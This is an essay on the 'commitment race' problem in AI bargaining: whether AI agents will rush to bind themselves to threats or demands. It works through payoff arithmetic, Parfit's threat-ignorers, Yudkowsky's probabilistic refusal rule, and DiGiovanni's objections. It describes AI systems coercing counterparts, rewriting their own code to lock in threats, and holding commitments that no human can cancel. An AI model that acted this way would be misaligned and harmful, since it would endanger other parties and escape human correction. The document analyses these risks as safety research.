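# Objections to the commitment race worry, and the conditions under which it dissolves

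## What a commitment race is, and what an objection has to show

In a commitment race, each party to a bargain or conflict gains by binding itself before the others do, but committing early means deciding with less knowledge. A commitment here is any step that makes an agent act in a stated way later, even if it would then prefer not to. Examples include signing a contract with a ruinous penalty clause or, for a software agent, changing its own code.

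The idea that a bargainer can profit by irrevocably binding itself is old. *The Theory and Practice of Blackmail* (Ellsberg 1968), the text of a 1959 lecture, puts such self-binding first among four ways of getting a victim to believe a threat. *The "Commitment Races" problem* (Kokotajlo 2019), a post on an online forum for AI safety research, gave the usual form to the worry about what happens when the parties are AI systems and all see this advantage at once.

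### Kokotajlo's argument

The argument concerns agents that Kokotajlo calls consequentialists. He uses the word more narrowly than philosophers do, so "narrow consequentialist" is a safer label. A narrow consequentialist looks only at the future consequences of its actions and gives no weight to how its present options came about. If handing its wallet to a robber is now its best option, it does so, even if the robber deliberately arranged this. Whether real AI systems will be like this is an open empirical question.

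Kokotajlo calls such agents bullies, because they threaten anyone who seems likely to give in and unlikely to retaliate, and cowards, because they give in to credible threats themselves unless their reputation matters enough to stop them. When two of them meet, whichever commits first controls the other.

He illustrates this with Chicken, a standard game in which two drivers head straight for each other. Each wants the other to swerve, but if neither does, both die. A driver who visibly throws the steering wheel out of the window wins, since the other can now only swerve or crash. But the other driver can throw out a wheel too, and if both do so without knowing that the other has, they are certain to crash.

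Kokotajlo argues that the agents would all do better if they all learned more before binding themselves, but that each does better individually by committing earlier, while it still knows little. So even an agent capable of foreseeing the bad outcome may bind itself before it has thought that far ahead. He thinks AI systems make this worse because they could take on a devastating commitment simply by altering their code. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) lists commitment races among the dangers of many AI systems interacting, and adds that people have a reason to hand such decisions to AI agents, because some commitments are credible only if no human can cancel them.

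### "First" does not mean earlier by the clock

Moving first in a commitment race means choosing before one learns of the other's choice, in the hope that the other will learn of one's own. Suppose Alice binds herself on Monday and Bob, having heard nothing about it, binds himself on Tuesday. Bob chose later, but he did not adapt to Alice's commitment, so they will crash. Now suppose that on Monday Alice can predict with certainty what Bob will bind himself to on Tuesday. If she is a narrow consequentialist, she gives way before he has done anything.

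DiGiovanni's *A high-level model of AI bargaining* (2026), published by the Center on Long-Term Risk, a group that studies conflict between AI systems, models this directly. In this model, bargaining proper begins once both agents know which procedure for making and answering demands the other has committed to. Before then, each can think, make commitments, or open and close the channels through which it would learn of the other's commitments.

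DiGiovanni's *Taboo "equilibrium"* explains why an agent might choose not to learn what another agent has committed to. Bob could remove the risk of conflict by looking up Alice's commitment before making his own. But Alice can foresee this, and because someone who looks probably intends to adapt, she has an incentive to commit to demanding more from Bob if he looks. Bob therefore has to choose between a bad deal without conflict and a chance at a better deal that risks it. Depending on his values, his appetite for risk and his beliefs about Alice, he may prefer to commit without looking.

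An agent can also bind all its decisions at once by becoming updateless. An ordinary agent does what is best given what it has observed. An updateless agent follows the policy that looked best given its earlier beliefs, whatever it has since observed. In a well-known thought experiment, a very good predictor tosses a coin. On heads, it pays the agent $10,000, but only if it predicts that the agent would have handed over $100 on tails. The coin lands tails, and the predictor asks for the $100. An ordinary agent refuses, but an updateless agent pays because, before the toss, a policy of paying had a much higher expected value than a policy of refusing.

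An updateless agent that once judged "never take less than half" to be the best bargaining policy will stick to it even against a counterpart who has already committed to demanding more than half. Kokotajlo compares going updateless to making many commitments at once, and he thinks narrow consequentialists have strong reasons to do it as early as they can. But the policy is only as good as the earlier beliefs behind it. An agent that went updateless while convinced that nearly everybody yields would keep making greedy demands long after meeting people who don't.

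He thought the pressure would be worst in acausal bargaining, where the parties never communicate and each only reasons about what the others would do. They can't bluff, because each is in effect reading the others' thoughts, and any further thinking might lead a party to discover something to yield to.

### Ten dollars

Two parties have $10 to divide, and a fair split is $5 each. An early committer, meaning an agent that binds itself to a demand before learning what its counterpart will do, demands $8. If the counterpart gives in, it gets $2. If it refuses, they clash and both get nothing.

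This is Chicken played for money. For a counterpart that has already learned of the demand, it is also the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes a division, the other accepts or refuses it, and refusal leaves both with nothing. A yielder is an agent that gives in to a commitment it has learned of whenever giving in is then the better option. Here a yielder takes the 2, because refusing would leave it with 0.

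When is the demand for 8 a good bet? Write d for the demand, f for the fair share, c for what the demander gets in a clash, and p for the chance that the counterpart yields. Demanding brings p·d + (1 − p)·c on average, and the fair split brings f. Demanding pays if

p > (f − c) / (d − c)

The right-hand side is the break-even rate, the share of counterparts that must yield before an early demand does better than a fair split. Here it is 5/8, or 62.5%. If the demander loses 10 in a clash instead of getting nothing, the rate rises to 15/18, about 83%.

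This basic structure, in which a victim resists or complies and a threatener punishes or doesn't, is the one in Ellsberg's lecture. Ellsberg also warns that payoffs and risks are subjective estimates. Whether anyone demands 8 therefore depends on how often the demander expects others to yield, and that expectation may be far from the true rate.

So far only one party has committed. Now suppose the members of a large population meet in random pairs, a share r of them commit early to 8, and everyone else yields. An early committer gets 8 from a yielder and nothing from another early committer, so it averages 8(1 − r). A yielder gets 5 from another yielder and 2 from an early committer, so it averages 5 − 3r.

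| Share committing early | Early committer's average | Yielder's average | Meetings that end in a clash | Average over everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 8.0 (for the first to try it) | 5.0 | 0% | 5.0 |
| 30% | 5.6 | 4.1 | 9% | 4.55 |
| 60% | 3.2 | 3.2 | 36% | 3.2 |
| 80% | 1.6 | 2.6 | 64% | 1.8 |
| 100% | 0.0 | 2.0 (for the first to stop) | 100% | 0.0 |

Parties gain by committing early until 60% of them do so, and above that share early committers gain by leaving the group, so the race limits itself. But at 60%, 36% of meetings are clashes and the average party gets 3.2 instead of 5, a loss of more than a third.

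(It may look odd that only 40% of counterparts yield at that point, when the break-even rate was 62.5%. The 62.5% is for a party whose alternative is a sure 5. Once others are committing, the alternative is worse: a party that holds back averages 3.2, and 3.2 is 40% of 8.)

If each side loses 10 in a clash and everything else stays the same, committing stops being an advantage once 20% of the population commits. At that point, only 4% of meetings are clashes and the average payoff is 4.4. Making clashes more harmful therefore makes them rarer. That is some comfort, but less if a clash is a war that nobody recovers from, because 4% is then a high rate.

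One reason to doubt this model is that its population contains no refusers, agents who deny early committers any gain even at a cost to themselves. In *The Evolution of Bargaining Behavior*, Ellingsen (1997) analysed a similar model in which "obstinate" agents, whose demands do not depend on the opponent, meet "sophisticated" agents who adapt. When the size of the pie is certain, evolution favours obstinate agents who insist on at least half, and everyone ends up with an equal split. An earlier version of the paper (Ellingsen 1995) described the winning strategy as accepting any share of one half or more and rejecting anything smaller. This is a much better outcome than the 60% in the model above. In sufficiently noisy environments, however, the sophisticated agents survive, greedy obstinate agents exploit them, and conflict occurs with positive probability.

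The other doubt is whether a population of agents that each bind themselves once would ever reach 60%. To get there, they must know, or be able to learn, roughly how many others are committing. Suppose every party believes that 30% of the others will commit. Then committing looks worth 5.6 and not committing 4.1, so all of them commit and all of them get nothing. DiGiovanni argues that we should expect mistakes of this general kind among AI bargainers. Game theorists usually predict a Nash equilibrium, in which each party's choice is the best reply to what the others actually do (the 60% point is one). But an agent that gathers enough information to make that prediction sensible may get a worse deal as a result, so it has a reason to stay ignorant until it has locked in its choice.

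Two parties can also clash without either being greedy. Kokotajlo gives the example of two AI systems that both commit early to punishing bullies but define bullying slightly differently. One counts any demand above the Nash bargaining solution, the division that maximises the product of the two parties' gains. The other uses the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, which gives each party the same fraction of the most it could get. In the plain $10 case, both formulas give each party $5. But if Bob has no use for more than $6, the Nash formula still gives $5 each, while Kalai-Smorodinsky gives Alice $6.25 and Bob $3.75. If Alice has committed to the Kalai-Smorodinsky division and Bob to the Nash division, she claims $6.25 and he claims $5, which add up to $11.25. Each sees the other as the bully, and they fight even though both were willing to share the money fairly.

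### Three things "dissolve" might mean

People who think the worry dissolves may have any of three claims in mind, and evidence for one is often poor evidence for another.

They may mean that races will not start. In the $10 case, a race does not start if parties expect fewer than 62.5% of their counterparts to yield, because then nobody has a reason to be the first to demand $8.

Objectors may mean that races start but stop early. The 60% result is a claim of this sort, and it shows that such a claim can be little reassurance by itself. Anyone who makes it also has to estimate how many parties have bound themselves by the time the race stops, and how many clashes that implies.

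Or they may mean that races do little damage, because clashes are rare, mild, or reversible. This could be true even if everyone raced. If a clash still left each side with $4.50, universal racing would waste only a tenth of the pie. Kokotajlo considered a more optimistic version, in which any AI that falls for "commit now, before the others do" will also fall for many other silly arguments of the same form, and so be too incompetent to hurt anyone. He replied that we should hope so but not count on it, which seems about right.

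The fact that a clash is bad for both sides does not by itself establish any of the three. DiGiovanni's *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* (2023) argues more generally that agents may risk a conflict that would be costly for everyone, because those with extreme enough preferences or expectations may find the gamble worthwhile. Here the preferences need not be extreme. A party that expects 70% of counterparts to yield has an expected payoff of 5.6 from demanding 8, and it can make that demand while knowing that 0 is worse than 5.

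How much an objection has to show also depends on how much Kokotajlo claimed, which is less than his critics sometimes suppose. He labelled his claims "weakly held" and said he was not predicting disastrous commitments as the default outcome. He thought the stakes were high enough that the problem deserved far more thought than it was getting. An argument that races are unlikely therefore counts against his position in proportion to how unlikely it makes them.

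Five objections recur. The most direct is that sensible agents do not reward early commitment, so the early committer has nobody to exploit. A second, more practical objection is that a commitment the counterpart cannot see or check gives them no reason to yield. A third is that waiting to learn is worth more than moving first, since a party that binds itself early may bind itself to the wrong thing. A fourth is that an agent that will meet many others has to consider how a reputation for making demands or giving in will affect its later encounters. The fifth is that outsiders may punish coercive commitments, which would reduce the early committer's gains.

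## First objection: sensible agents do not reward early commitment

An early demand for $8 is profitable only if enough counterparts give in to it. Several writers have argued that sensible agents would give in too rarely to make it profitable, so nobody would gain by committing first. Philosophers worked out a strict version of this argument long before anyone wrote about AI systems racing to commit.

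### Parfit and Gauthier on threats

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit imagines people who never do anything they believe will be worse for themselves, and who are transparent, meaning that others can see what they are disposed to do. If one of them becomes a threat-fulfiller, someone who always carries out his threats even when doing so is worse for him, he can announce that he won't cooperate unless he gets the largest share of the benefits. The others will give it to him, because refusing would leave them with less. His threat is like the demand for $8, and the others can see that he isn't bluffing.

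Parfit uses "threat" narrowly. If Alice says she will do something unless Bob complies, she is making a threat if doing it would be worse for both of them, and giving a warning if it would be worse only for Bob. A bank that says it will repossess a house if the owner stops paying the mortgage is giving a warning, since it would rather have the house than nothing. The argument is only about threats, and nobody in this debate thinks a sensible agent should ignore warnings like the bank's.

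In Parfit's example "My Slavery", two people share a desert island, and one of them, a threat-fulfiller, has a bomb that could blow it up. By regularly threatening to set it off, he forces the other to work for him. He only has to leave his slave a life worth living, since otherwise giving in would be no better than dying. The slave can't escape by killing him, because the bomb explodes unless the threatener regularly dials a secret number.

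The slave escapes by visibly becoming a threat-ignorer, someone who ignores threats even when he knows that doing so will be worse for him. The master sees that another threat would get them both killed and gain him nothing, so he stops making threats. (In Parfit's sequel, the master forgets this for a moment, and both die.) The escape works because the master can see the change and because he carelessly failed to announce in advance that he would keep making threats whatever the slave became.

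Parfit thought it was rational to become a threat-ignorer, but he did not think this made it rational to ignore a threat that will certainly be carried out. On his view, a person can have good reason to acquire a disposition that later makes him act irrationally. More recent defenders of the objection mostly think that ignoring the threat is itself the right choice.

In *Morals by Agreement* (1986), David Gauthier tried to derive morality from self-interest, and he also wanted to rule out threats between rational bargainers. His first reason for excluding them is that a threatener would not follow through once talks had failed, because it would only be hurting itself. This is weak, because Gauthier's agents can bind themselves to other actions that leave them worse off, and he doesn't explain why they couldn't bind themselves to carry out threats. His better reason is that carrying out a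 threat makes both parties worse off, so two parties deciding in advance whether both or neither may make threats would usually prefer neither.

An example close to one of Gauthier's shows how far he would take this. Big and Little are stranded on an island. Big, who is stronger, takes all the fruit and beats Little to make him tend a garden. Both would do better if Big stopped the beatings and Little worked voluntarily, so Big proposes this. A yielder would accept. Gauthier thinks Little should hold out for the terms they would have reached if Big had never coerced him. But if those terms would leave Big with no reason to deal, Gauthier thinks Little should settle for what he can get. This seems a large exception, since a strong enough bully will often have no reason to accept fair terms.

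### Accepting some of the time

A threat-ignorer who meets a committed demand for $8 always ends up with nothing. Commenting on Kokotajlo's post, the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote that commitment races happen only between agents who would "act like idiots" when they meet one that seems to have committed. He proposed a gentler policy than ignoring threats. If somebody demands $6 of the $10 and Yudkowsky thinks $5 is fair, he agrees with a probability slightly below 5/6. The demander then averages slightly less than $6 × 5/6 = $5, which is what asking for half would have earned.

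The same calculation works for any unfair demand. If a clash leaves the demander with nothing, the earlier formula gives a break-even acceptance rate of 5/d for a demand of d. A refuser who accepts slightly less often than that makes the demand worth slightly less than 5 to the demander.

| Demand | Refuser's chance of accepting (just under) | Demander's average (just under) | Refuser's average (just under) | What a yielder gets | Cost of refusing |
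|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $6 | 5/6, or 83% | 5 | 3.33 | 4 | 0.67 |
| $7 | 5/7, or 71% | 5 | 2.14 | 3 | 0.86 |
| $8 | 5/8, or 62.5% | 5 | 1.25 | 2 | 0.75 |
| $9 | 5/9, or 56% | 5 | 0.56 | 1 | 0.44 |

If the demand is for $8, then, the refuser gets $1.25 on average, while someone who yields gets $2. The policy never costs more than about 86 cents on average, and it costs nothing if the demander foresees it and asks for $5.

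This is the most lenient policy that still takes away the profit. A reader of one essay on the subject suggested a simpler rule of accepting with a probability equal to the share offered. Offered $2 of $10, such an agent accepts 20% of the time. This rule also works, because the demander does best by asking for half, but it destroys far more money than the lenient policy, which accepts 62% of the time.

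Yudkowsky insists that refusal is not meant as retaliation. He does not want the refuser to threaten whatever the demander would hate most, partly because he doesn't want a world full of agents who do that to each other. Someone who asks for too much may also have made an honest mistake about what is fair. In *planecrash*, a long work of online fiction, he has children learn the rule while dividing twelve sweets. They accept a 7:5 split slightly less than 6/7 of the time. They accept an 8:4 split less than 6/8 of the time, by a slightly larger margin, so that a greedier proposal does slightly worse than a modest one. Later the children earn the sweets by solving puzzles. One of them sometimes works harder, and they honestly disagree about what each deserves. They still sometimes reject each other's proposals, but nobody resents it, because everyone knows the others are following the same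 rule.

Yudkowsky's gentler rule also needs to deter fewer people than a policy of never giving in to be worth adopting. Suppose Bob keeps meeting parties who would demand 8 from a yielder. A share q of them notice his policy and settle for 5 each, and the rest demand 8 anyway. If he follows Yudkowsky's rule, he averages 5q + 1.25(1 − q), which beats the yielder's 2 when q is above 20%. If he never gives in, he averages 5q, so q has to be above 40%. If each side instead loses 10 in a clash, Yudkowsky's rule tells him to accept slightly less than 83% of the time, and he averages about 0 against those who demand 8. The threshold then rises to 40% for Yudkowsky's rule and 80% for never giving in. So a strict threat-ignorer needs to be surer that others can see its policy than an agent that follows Yudkowsky's rule does.

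### Why slightly less, and how much less

Yudkowsky gave an earlier version of the idea in *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation* (2013). In his example, two players play a prisoner's dilemma four times. They get 12 points each if both always cooperate and 8 each if neither ever does. Suppose one player insists on betraying the other once while the other always cooperates, which would give the betrayer 14 points and the victim 9. Yudkowsky thinks the victim should refuse, even though 9 is more than 8, because otherwise everyone who can predict the victim will offer only that. But the victim can accept an outcome such as 10 for itself and 11 for the other player, because the player who insisted on it still gets less than the 12 that fair play would have brought.

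The principle is to accept an unfair bargain only if the other side also does worse than it would have under a fair one. In the $10 game, no unfair division meets this condition on its own, because whatever Bob loses Alice gains. Bob can meet it by accepting at random. If Alice demands $8 and he accepts slightly less than 5/8 of the time, she gets just under $5 on average and he gets just under $1.25.

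If Bob accepted a demand for 8 exactly 5/8 of the time, Alice would average 5 whether she asked for 5 or 8, and would have no reason to prefer the fair demand. Readers of the 2013 post argued about whether this matters. One proposed a scheme with no penalty for claiming too much. It wastes less, and neither player can gain by departing from it. Another objected that some agents, when two outcomes are equally good for themselves, will pick the one that is worse for the other party. Against an agent like that, Bob gets 1.25 instead of 5, and a tiny penalty would have prevented this.

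However, a tiny penalty is enough only if everyone refuses. Yudkowsky pointed out in the same discussion that a few exploitable agents in the population give everyone else a reason to shift their idea of fairness, unless the others penalise unfair demands steeply enough to outweigh it. In the $10 case, if 10% of counterparts always yield and Alice can't tell who they are, the refusers must accept a demand for $8 less than 58% of the time to keep its average value below $5. That limit falls to 46% if 30% of counterparts yield, and to 25% if half do. Above 62.5%, the demand pays even if everyone else always refuses.

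| Share who always yield | Highest acceptance rate for refusers that still makes a demand for 8 unprofitable | What refusers average when they face the demand |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 62.5% | 1.25 |
| 10% | 58% | 1.17 |
| 30% | 46% | 0.93 |
| 50% | 25% | 0.50 |
| 62.5% or more | none | – |

This seems to me the most important qualification of the whole objection.

Agents who refuse early demands can protect themselves only as part of a population. The more agents in it who yield, the more often the refusers have to turn down money to make early demands unprofitable.

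### Why committing earlier does not help

Throwing the steering wheel out of the window works on a yielder because it changes which of the yielder's options is better. While Alice can still back down, Bob may hope to get $5 by holding out. Once she can't, $2 is the most he can get. A refuser instead uses the size of the demand to calculate how often it can accept without making the demand profitable. When Alice committed doesn't affect that calculation.

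For the same reason, Bob doesn't need to hurry. He can work out his answer when the demand arrives, provided it is the answer Alice would have predicted.

More generally, Yudkowsky finds it hard to believe that very intelligent agents would end up in a race where the $9 goes to whoever commits first, having thought less about the other party. He had been similarly suspicious of the standard view that two perfectly rational players who know everything about each other must still betray each other in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, and that suspicion led him to develop his own decision theory. Such suspicion is a reason to look for a solution, but it doesn't show that one exists.

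Mikhail Samin applied the rule to Chicken in a 2024 essay on giving in to threats without encouraging them. In his version, each driver loses 100 in a crash. If only one swerves, that driver loses 1 and the other gains 5. If both swerve, neither gains anything. The fair arrangement is to toss a coin for who swerves, which is worth 2 to each. A driver who commits to going straight would also average 2 if the other swerved 102/105 of the time, or about 97.1%. Samin therefore has the other driver swerve 97% of the time, so the committed driver averages 1.85, slightly less than from the coin toss.

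The driver who follows the rule averages −3.97, compared with −1 for always swerving and −100 for never swerving. By the same calculation as before, the rule is worth following if it deters about half of those who would otherwise commit to going straight, whereas never swerving has to deter 97% of them. But the 3% chance of a crash has to be real, because if Bob secretly planned to swerve every time and Alice could tell, she would commit to going straight.

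Samin would treat a player whose behaviour is completely fixed, which he describes as a "stone" with a threat written on it, like any other demander. One reader objected that a driver who sees a boulder rolling towards the car will obviously swerve, so agents have a reason to make themselves look like boulders. Samin replied that it depends on where the boulder came from. If somebody pushed it because drivers swerve, then swerving causes more boulders to roll, whereas swerving for a natural boulder does not.

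Defenders of the objection answer the claim that an immovable demander always wins by pointing to the earlier decision to become immovable. By the time Bob refuses, the demander can no longer change its mind. But his refusal lowers the value of that earlier decision, and whoever made it could have chosen otherwise. Similarly, if someone sends a representative with no authority to negotiate, Bob's refusal is aimed at the sender.

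Hiding the decision to commit doesn't help for long either. If most fixed positions in bargaining exist because someone wanted to exploit agents who yield, counterparts will learn to suspect all fixed positions.

One participant in this debate came to see a possibly fatal flaw in his own argument that races end fairly. Suppose Alice committed herself when she could not foresee anything about Bob's policy. Then the prospect of his refusal can't have deterred her, and refusing only costs him money. So Bob might add an exception and yield to anyone who committed before they could have known about the exception. This seems to improve his results without encouraging anyone to commit early. But if many agents reason this way, committing in ignorance becomes a winning move again, even though nobody who makes it knows that it is. One possible answer is that even a simple agent can guess roughly how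 a more complicated one will treat greedy demands, so few of those making demands are wholly ignorant, but it is hard to say how far that is true.

### Extending the rule to richer bargains

The $10 case is easy because there is one thing to divide and an obvious fair split. In most bargains the parties can also help or harm each other, and a refuser needs some idea of what is fair to tell which demands are excessive. *Cooperative Oracles* (2017) made the 2013 idea more formal by giving each player a "fair set", meaning the outcomes in which that player doesn't feel exploited. But the formalism takes each player's fair set as given.

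A series of posts from 2022 tries to work out the fair point itself, in a way that doesn't reward threats. It starts from an existing method for two players who can pay each other, the CoCo ("cooperative-competitive") value. The players split the largest total they can produce together into equal shares, then adjust the shares according to an imaginary fight. *Less Threat-Dependent Bargaining Solutions?? (3/2)* explains that in this fight each side tries to maximise its own payoff minus the other side's.

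Suppose Alice and Bob get $5 each if they cooperate and nothing otherwise, and Alice acquires a button that, when pressed, costs Bob $6 and her nothing. In the imaginary fight she comes out $6 ahead, so half of that moves from Bob's share to hers. She gets $8 and Bob gets $2, without her ever pressing the button. An agent that bargains by this method gives others a reason to acquire ways of hurting it.

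The ROSE value, which the series goes on to propose, replaces the fight with a different question. How much could each player keep if it moved first and paid the other just enough to go along with whatever produces the largest total? Each player gets half the total, plus half the difference between its own answer and the other's:

share = ½ × (largest total) + ½ × (what this player could keep − what the other could keep)

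Without the button, the total is 10 and Bob could secure 5 by doing what is best for himself, so Alice could keep 5. The same is true for Bob, so they split the money equally. If Alice presses the button, the total falls to 4 and the amount Bob can secure falls to −1. She could then keep 4 − (−1) = 5, the same as before, so pressing the button gains her nothing.

The ROSE value does less well against harmful acts that benefit the person who carries them out. Suppose Alice can do something that gains her $10 and costs Bob $100. Bob pays her $55 not to do it under the CoCo value, but only $10 under the ROSE value. Since Alice would actually prefer to do it, Parfit would call her announcement a warning rather than a threat. But an agent could still profit from inventing such options.

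The ROSE value was proposed without certainty that it was the right solution, and without an argument deriving it from more basic assumptions about how agents behave. Some games also have more than one ROSE point, so the parties could still disagree over which to choose. The proposal's suggested remedy is that they bargain again over that choice, with less at stake each time.

### What the objection assumes

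Refusal deters a demander only if the demander can foresee it. Parfit's people are transparent, and Yudkowsky usually has in mind agents that can predict each other well. When agents are less transparent, a policy of refusing some of the time is especially hard to recognise. When Bob accepts a demand for 8, as he does more often than not, he looks exactly like someone who always yields. Alice would have to see how he makes decisions, or watch him make many of them, to know that he refuses such demands three times in eight.

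Refusing also deters a demander only if the demander responds to what it foresees. An agent that demands 8 from everyone, however unprofitable that is, won't be deterred, and each time Bob meets one, refusing costs him 75 cents more than yielding would. Refusing may still be worthwhile because it deters demanders who do respond. But if unresponsive demanders are common, a refuser does worse than a yielder.

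Bob also needs to know the payoffs. If Alice secretly gets $3 from a clash instead of nothing, her break-even rate for a demand of 8 is 2/5, so the demand is very profitable if Bob accepts 62% of the time. Samin advises refusing outright when Bob knows nothing about Alice's payoffs, and otherwise accepting rarely enough to be sure the threat is unprofitable. This protects Bob from exploitation, but it loses much of what made the rule gentler than Parfit's.

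Kokotajlo agreed with Yudkowsky about how rational agents would behave, but doubted whether the AI systems people actually build will be like that. Most accounts of rationality that an expert would offer today are, in his narrow sense, consequentialist, and narrow consequentialism works well enough when an agent has no one to bargain with. An AI could pick it up early in its development and be caught in a commitment race before it could change.

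He also thought there were reasons for optimism. An agent that understands commitment races has a reason to stop being a narrow consequentialist, and agents shaped by evolution or learning probably don't start out that way. They may have acquired defences against exploitation without doing any of the arithmetic above. He sketched an ordinary maximiser with an added classifier that rules out any action it judges would amount to being exploited. An adversary with a detailed simulation of the agent could search for forms of exploitation that the classifier misses, and an inaccurate classifier would also make the agent turn down good deals.

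Nobody has yet turned the acceptance rule into a general decision theory. Wei Dai, who first described updateless decision theory, replied to the exchange between Yudkowsky and Kokotajlo. He said he did not know how to generalise Yudkowsky's reasoning even informally, and was less sure than Yudkowsky that a good solution exists. He thought it just as plausible that clever agents would all try to win the race, or would settle into a mix of racing and cooperating.

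Finally, the two sides need roughly the same idea of a fair split. In 2013 Yudkowsky assumed a "magical" definition of fairness and asked what to do with it. For two strangers dividing $10, the obvious fair split is $5 each, but most bargains have no such obvious midpoint. A demander who sincerely believes that $6 of the $10 is fair will still be turned away about one time in six.

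## The reply that refusal is also a commitment made in ignorance

Parfit's story about the slave who becomes a threat-ignorer has a sequel, "How I End My Slavery", in which the master threatens the slave anyway. The master wants a coconut that the slave has just picked. Forgetting for a moment that the slave has changed, he threatens out of habit to blow them both up unless he gets it. The slave knows that the master always carries out his threats, but he has made himself believe that ignoring threats is rational. He keeps the coconut, and the bomb kills them both.

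Parfit is willing to call the slave "rationally irrational", since he had good reason to acquire the belief he acted on. But the refusal was a disaster for the slave and did nobody any good. Parfit says the same reasoning undermines a popular argument about promises. Showing that people benefit from believing in keeping promises, even when keeping them would be worse for them, does not show that keeping them is rational.

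If Parfit is right, a rational agent has to bind itself to refuse threats before they arrive, because refusing afterwards is a mistake. But even if Yudkowsky is right that refusing is still the best choice once the threat arrives, the refuser follows a policy that is good or bad depending on who turns out to be making demands. It keeps to that policy even when it meets someone for whom the policy was a mistake. An early committer does the same when it demands $8 and meets someone who won't yield.

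### Demanders that do not respond

DiGiovanni bases his case against the first objection on this similarity. In *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory*, he considers the advice to demand a fair share and turn down unfair demands in proportion to their unfairness. He thinks this solves the problem only if nearly all powerful bargainers adopt the same rule, or if the counterpart chooses its policy as a best response to the refuser's policy. He sees no good reason to be confident that the counterpart will do so. The refuser does not adapt to other people's demands, to avoid being exploited. The counterpart may not adapt either, having reasoned that many agents will comply with an unconditional demand.

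A reader objected that an agent might be able to see from its counterpart's code that the counterpart will reject a high demand. DiGiovanni replied that the argument works equally well in reverse. Bob's fixed refusal gives Alice a reason to ask for $5, and Alice's fixed demand for $8 gives Bob a reason to take $2. The outcome depends on who adapts to whom, and each would prefer that the other adapt.

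Philosophers had noticed the danger in this kind of reasoning much earlier. In *Weakly Self-Ratifying Strategies*, Gibbard (1992) compares two tests for a strategy. A strategy passes the standard test if no other would do better against the opponent's best reply to it. The other test compares how well each strategy would do against the opponent's best reply to that strategy, which amounts to choosing as if one moved first. In Chicken, this second test favours driving straight, since the best reply to that is to swerve, and two drivers who both use the test crash.

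Gibbard thinks people move from one test to the other because they confuse two thoughts. He imagines winning prizes of $58 and $67, which he can collect only by ticking the right total on a multiple-choice form. He is reliable at arithmetic, so he can truly say that if he is going to tick $130, then $130 is the total. But it would be silly to tick $130 for that reason. Likewise, a bargainer may be sure that its counterpart will foresee whatever it rationally decides, but it does not follow that the counterpart would have foreseen, and given way to, any policy the bargainer chose.

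Yudkowsky can answer that his refuser isn't making this mistake, because he has in mind agents that predict each other's policies. But if Alice and Bob are both trying to predict each other, they can't each settle on a policy only after seeing the other's. And more than one outcome passes the standard test, which is that each agent's policy is a best reply to the other's. If Bob follows the acceptance rule, Alice does best by asking for $5, and if she asks for $5, Bob does best by agreeing. If instead Bob will take $2 but nothing less, Alice does best by demanding $8, and Bob's best reply to that is to take the $2.

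Gibbard also shows that transparency doesn't guarantee mutual prediction. In ampeh, a Ghanaian children's game, one player tries to jump on the same foot as the other, who tries to avoid a match. Even if two robots playing it could each see the other's whole program, they couldn't both predict each other in time, since one would then always match and the other would always avoid a match, which is impossible. At least one must be too weak a reasoner to work out what the program it sees will do. Bargaining is less purely competitive than ampeh, so the proof doesn't carry over directly, but an agent that publishes its policy can't assume that everyone can work out what the policy implies.

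Yudkowsky's remark that races happen only between agents who "act like idiots" looks too strong, because a competent agent may demand 8 if it overestimates how many of its counterparts will yield. Kokotajlo pointed out that a strict refuser can't be exploited by threats, because exploitation requires that the exploiter benefit. In another exchange, DiGiovanni replied that this is almost trivially true. A demander that gets nothing has exploited nobody, but Bob still loses his money.

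DiGiovanni does not think greedy demands will be the norm. A fair demand is safer than an unfair one because a wider range of agents will accept it, and he expects that only agents with rather extreme values and little to lose will commit to aggression whatever happens. He thinks smart agents will probably avoid catastrophic conflict overall, but he objects that the refusal argument doesn't justify the confidence people place in it.

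### How many of them a refuser can afford

The earlier thresholds for refusal imply a limit on how many demanders can ignore Bob's policy before yielding becomes better for him. Suppose that, of those who would demand 8 from a yielder, a share u demand it whatever his policy is, and the rest settle for 5 when they see that he is a refuser. Then following the acceptance rule beats always yielding if u is below 80%, and never accepting beats always yielding if u is below 60%.

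| Share that demand 8 regardless | Always yield | Accept just under 5/8 | Accept 1/4 | Never accept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2.00 | 5.00 | 5.00 | 5.00 |
| 20% | 2.00 | 4.25 | 4.10 | 4.00 |
| 40% | 2.00 | 3.50 | 3.20 | 3.00 |
| 60% | 2.00 | 2.75 | 2.30 | 2.00 |
| 80% | 2.00 | 2.00 | 1.40 | 1.00 |
| 100% | 2.00 | 1.25 | 0.50 | 0.00 |

These thresholds favor refusal. If only half of the demanders ignore Bob's policy, he still gets 2.5 even if he never accepts. DiGiovanni's argument establishes only that some demanders are unresponsive, which is not enough to make refusal a bad idea. They would have to be a large majority of those who might demand 8. When each side loses 10 in a clash, however, the thresholds drop to 60% for the acceptance rule and 20% for never accepting, so a fairly small minority of unresponsive demanders is enough to make never accepting a bad idea.

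The size of u also depends on the policy itself. An early committer that can't see a particular counterpart's policy has to rely on its estimate of the whole population. Even if only one counterpart in ten yields, the demand looks profitable when the rest accept it 5/8 of the time. The most lenient form of refusal therefore doesn't discourage such a committer unless it is sure it will meet no yielders. Harsher refusal would, but it can tolerate fewer unresponsive demanders. When half the population yields, for example, a refuser must accept only a quarter of the time, and its policy stops being worthwhile once unresponsive demanders reach 67%.

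Bob would have trouble learning u from experience. Every demand for 8 he receives comes from someone his policy failed to deter, so each time he refuses, he sees only what he loses by refusing. The people his policy does deter ask for 5, and he can't tell them apart from people who always wanted to be fair.

### Shaping the other side's policy

The researcher Martín Soto put a related objection to Yudkowsky. Yudkowsky's rule is attractive because it gives the other player an incentive to ask for $5. But the other player could also give Bob an incentive to change his rule. It could check which division Bob's rule treats as fair and punish him according to how far that is from its own idea of fairness. Bob's best response would then be to change his rule.

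Suppose Alice thinks a fair split of the $10 is $7 for her and $3 for Bob, while Bob thinks an equal split is fair. If Alice proposes her split, Bob accepts slightly less than 5/7 of the time, so she averages just under the $5 she would get from an equal split. If Bob proposes an equal split, Alice accepts slightly less than 3/5 of the time, so he averages just under the $3 he would get from her split. Each therefore has a reason to propose the split the other considers fair. If neither does, about 29% of their bargains fail when Alice proposes and about 40% when Bob does.

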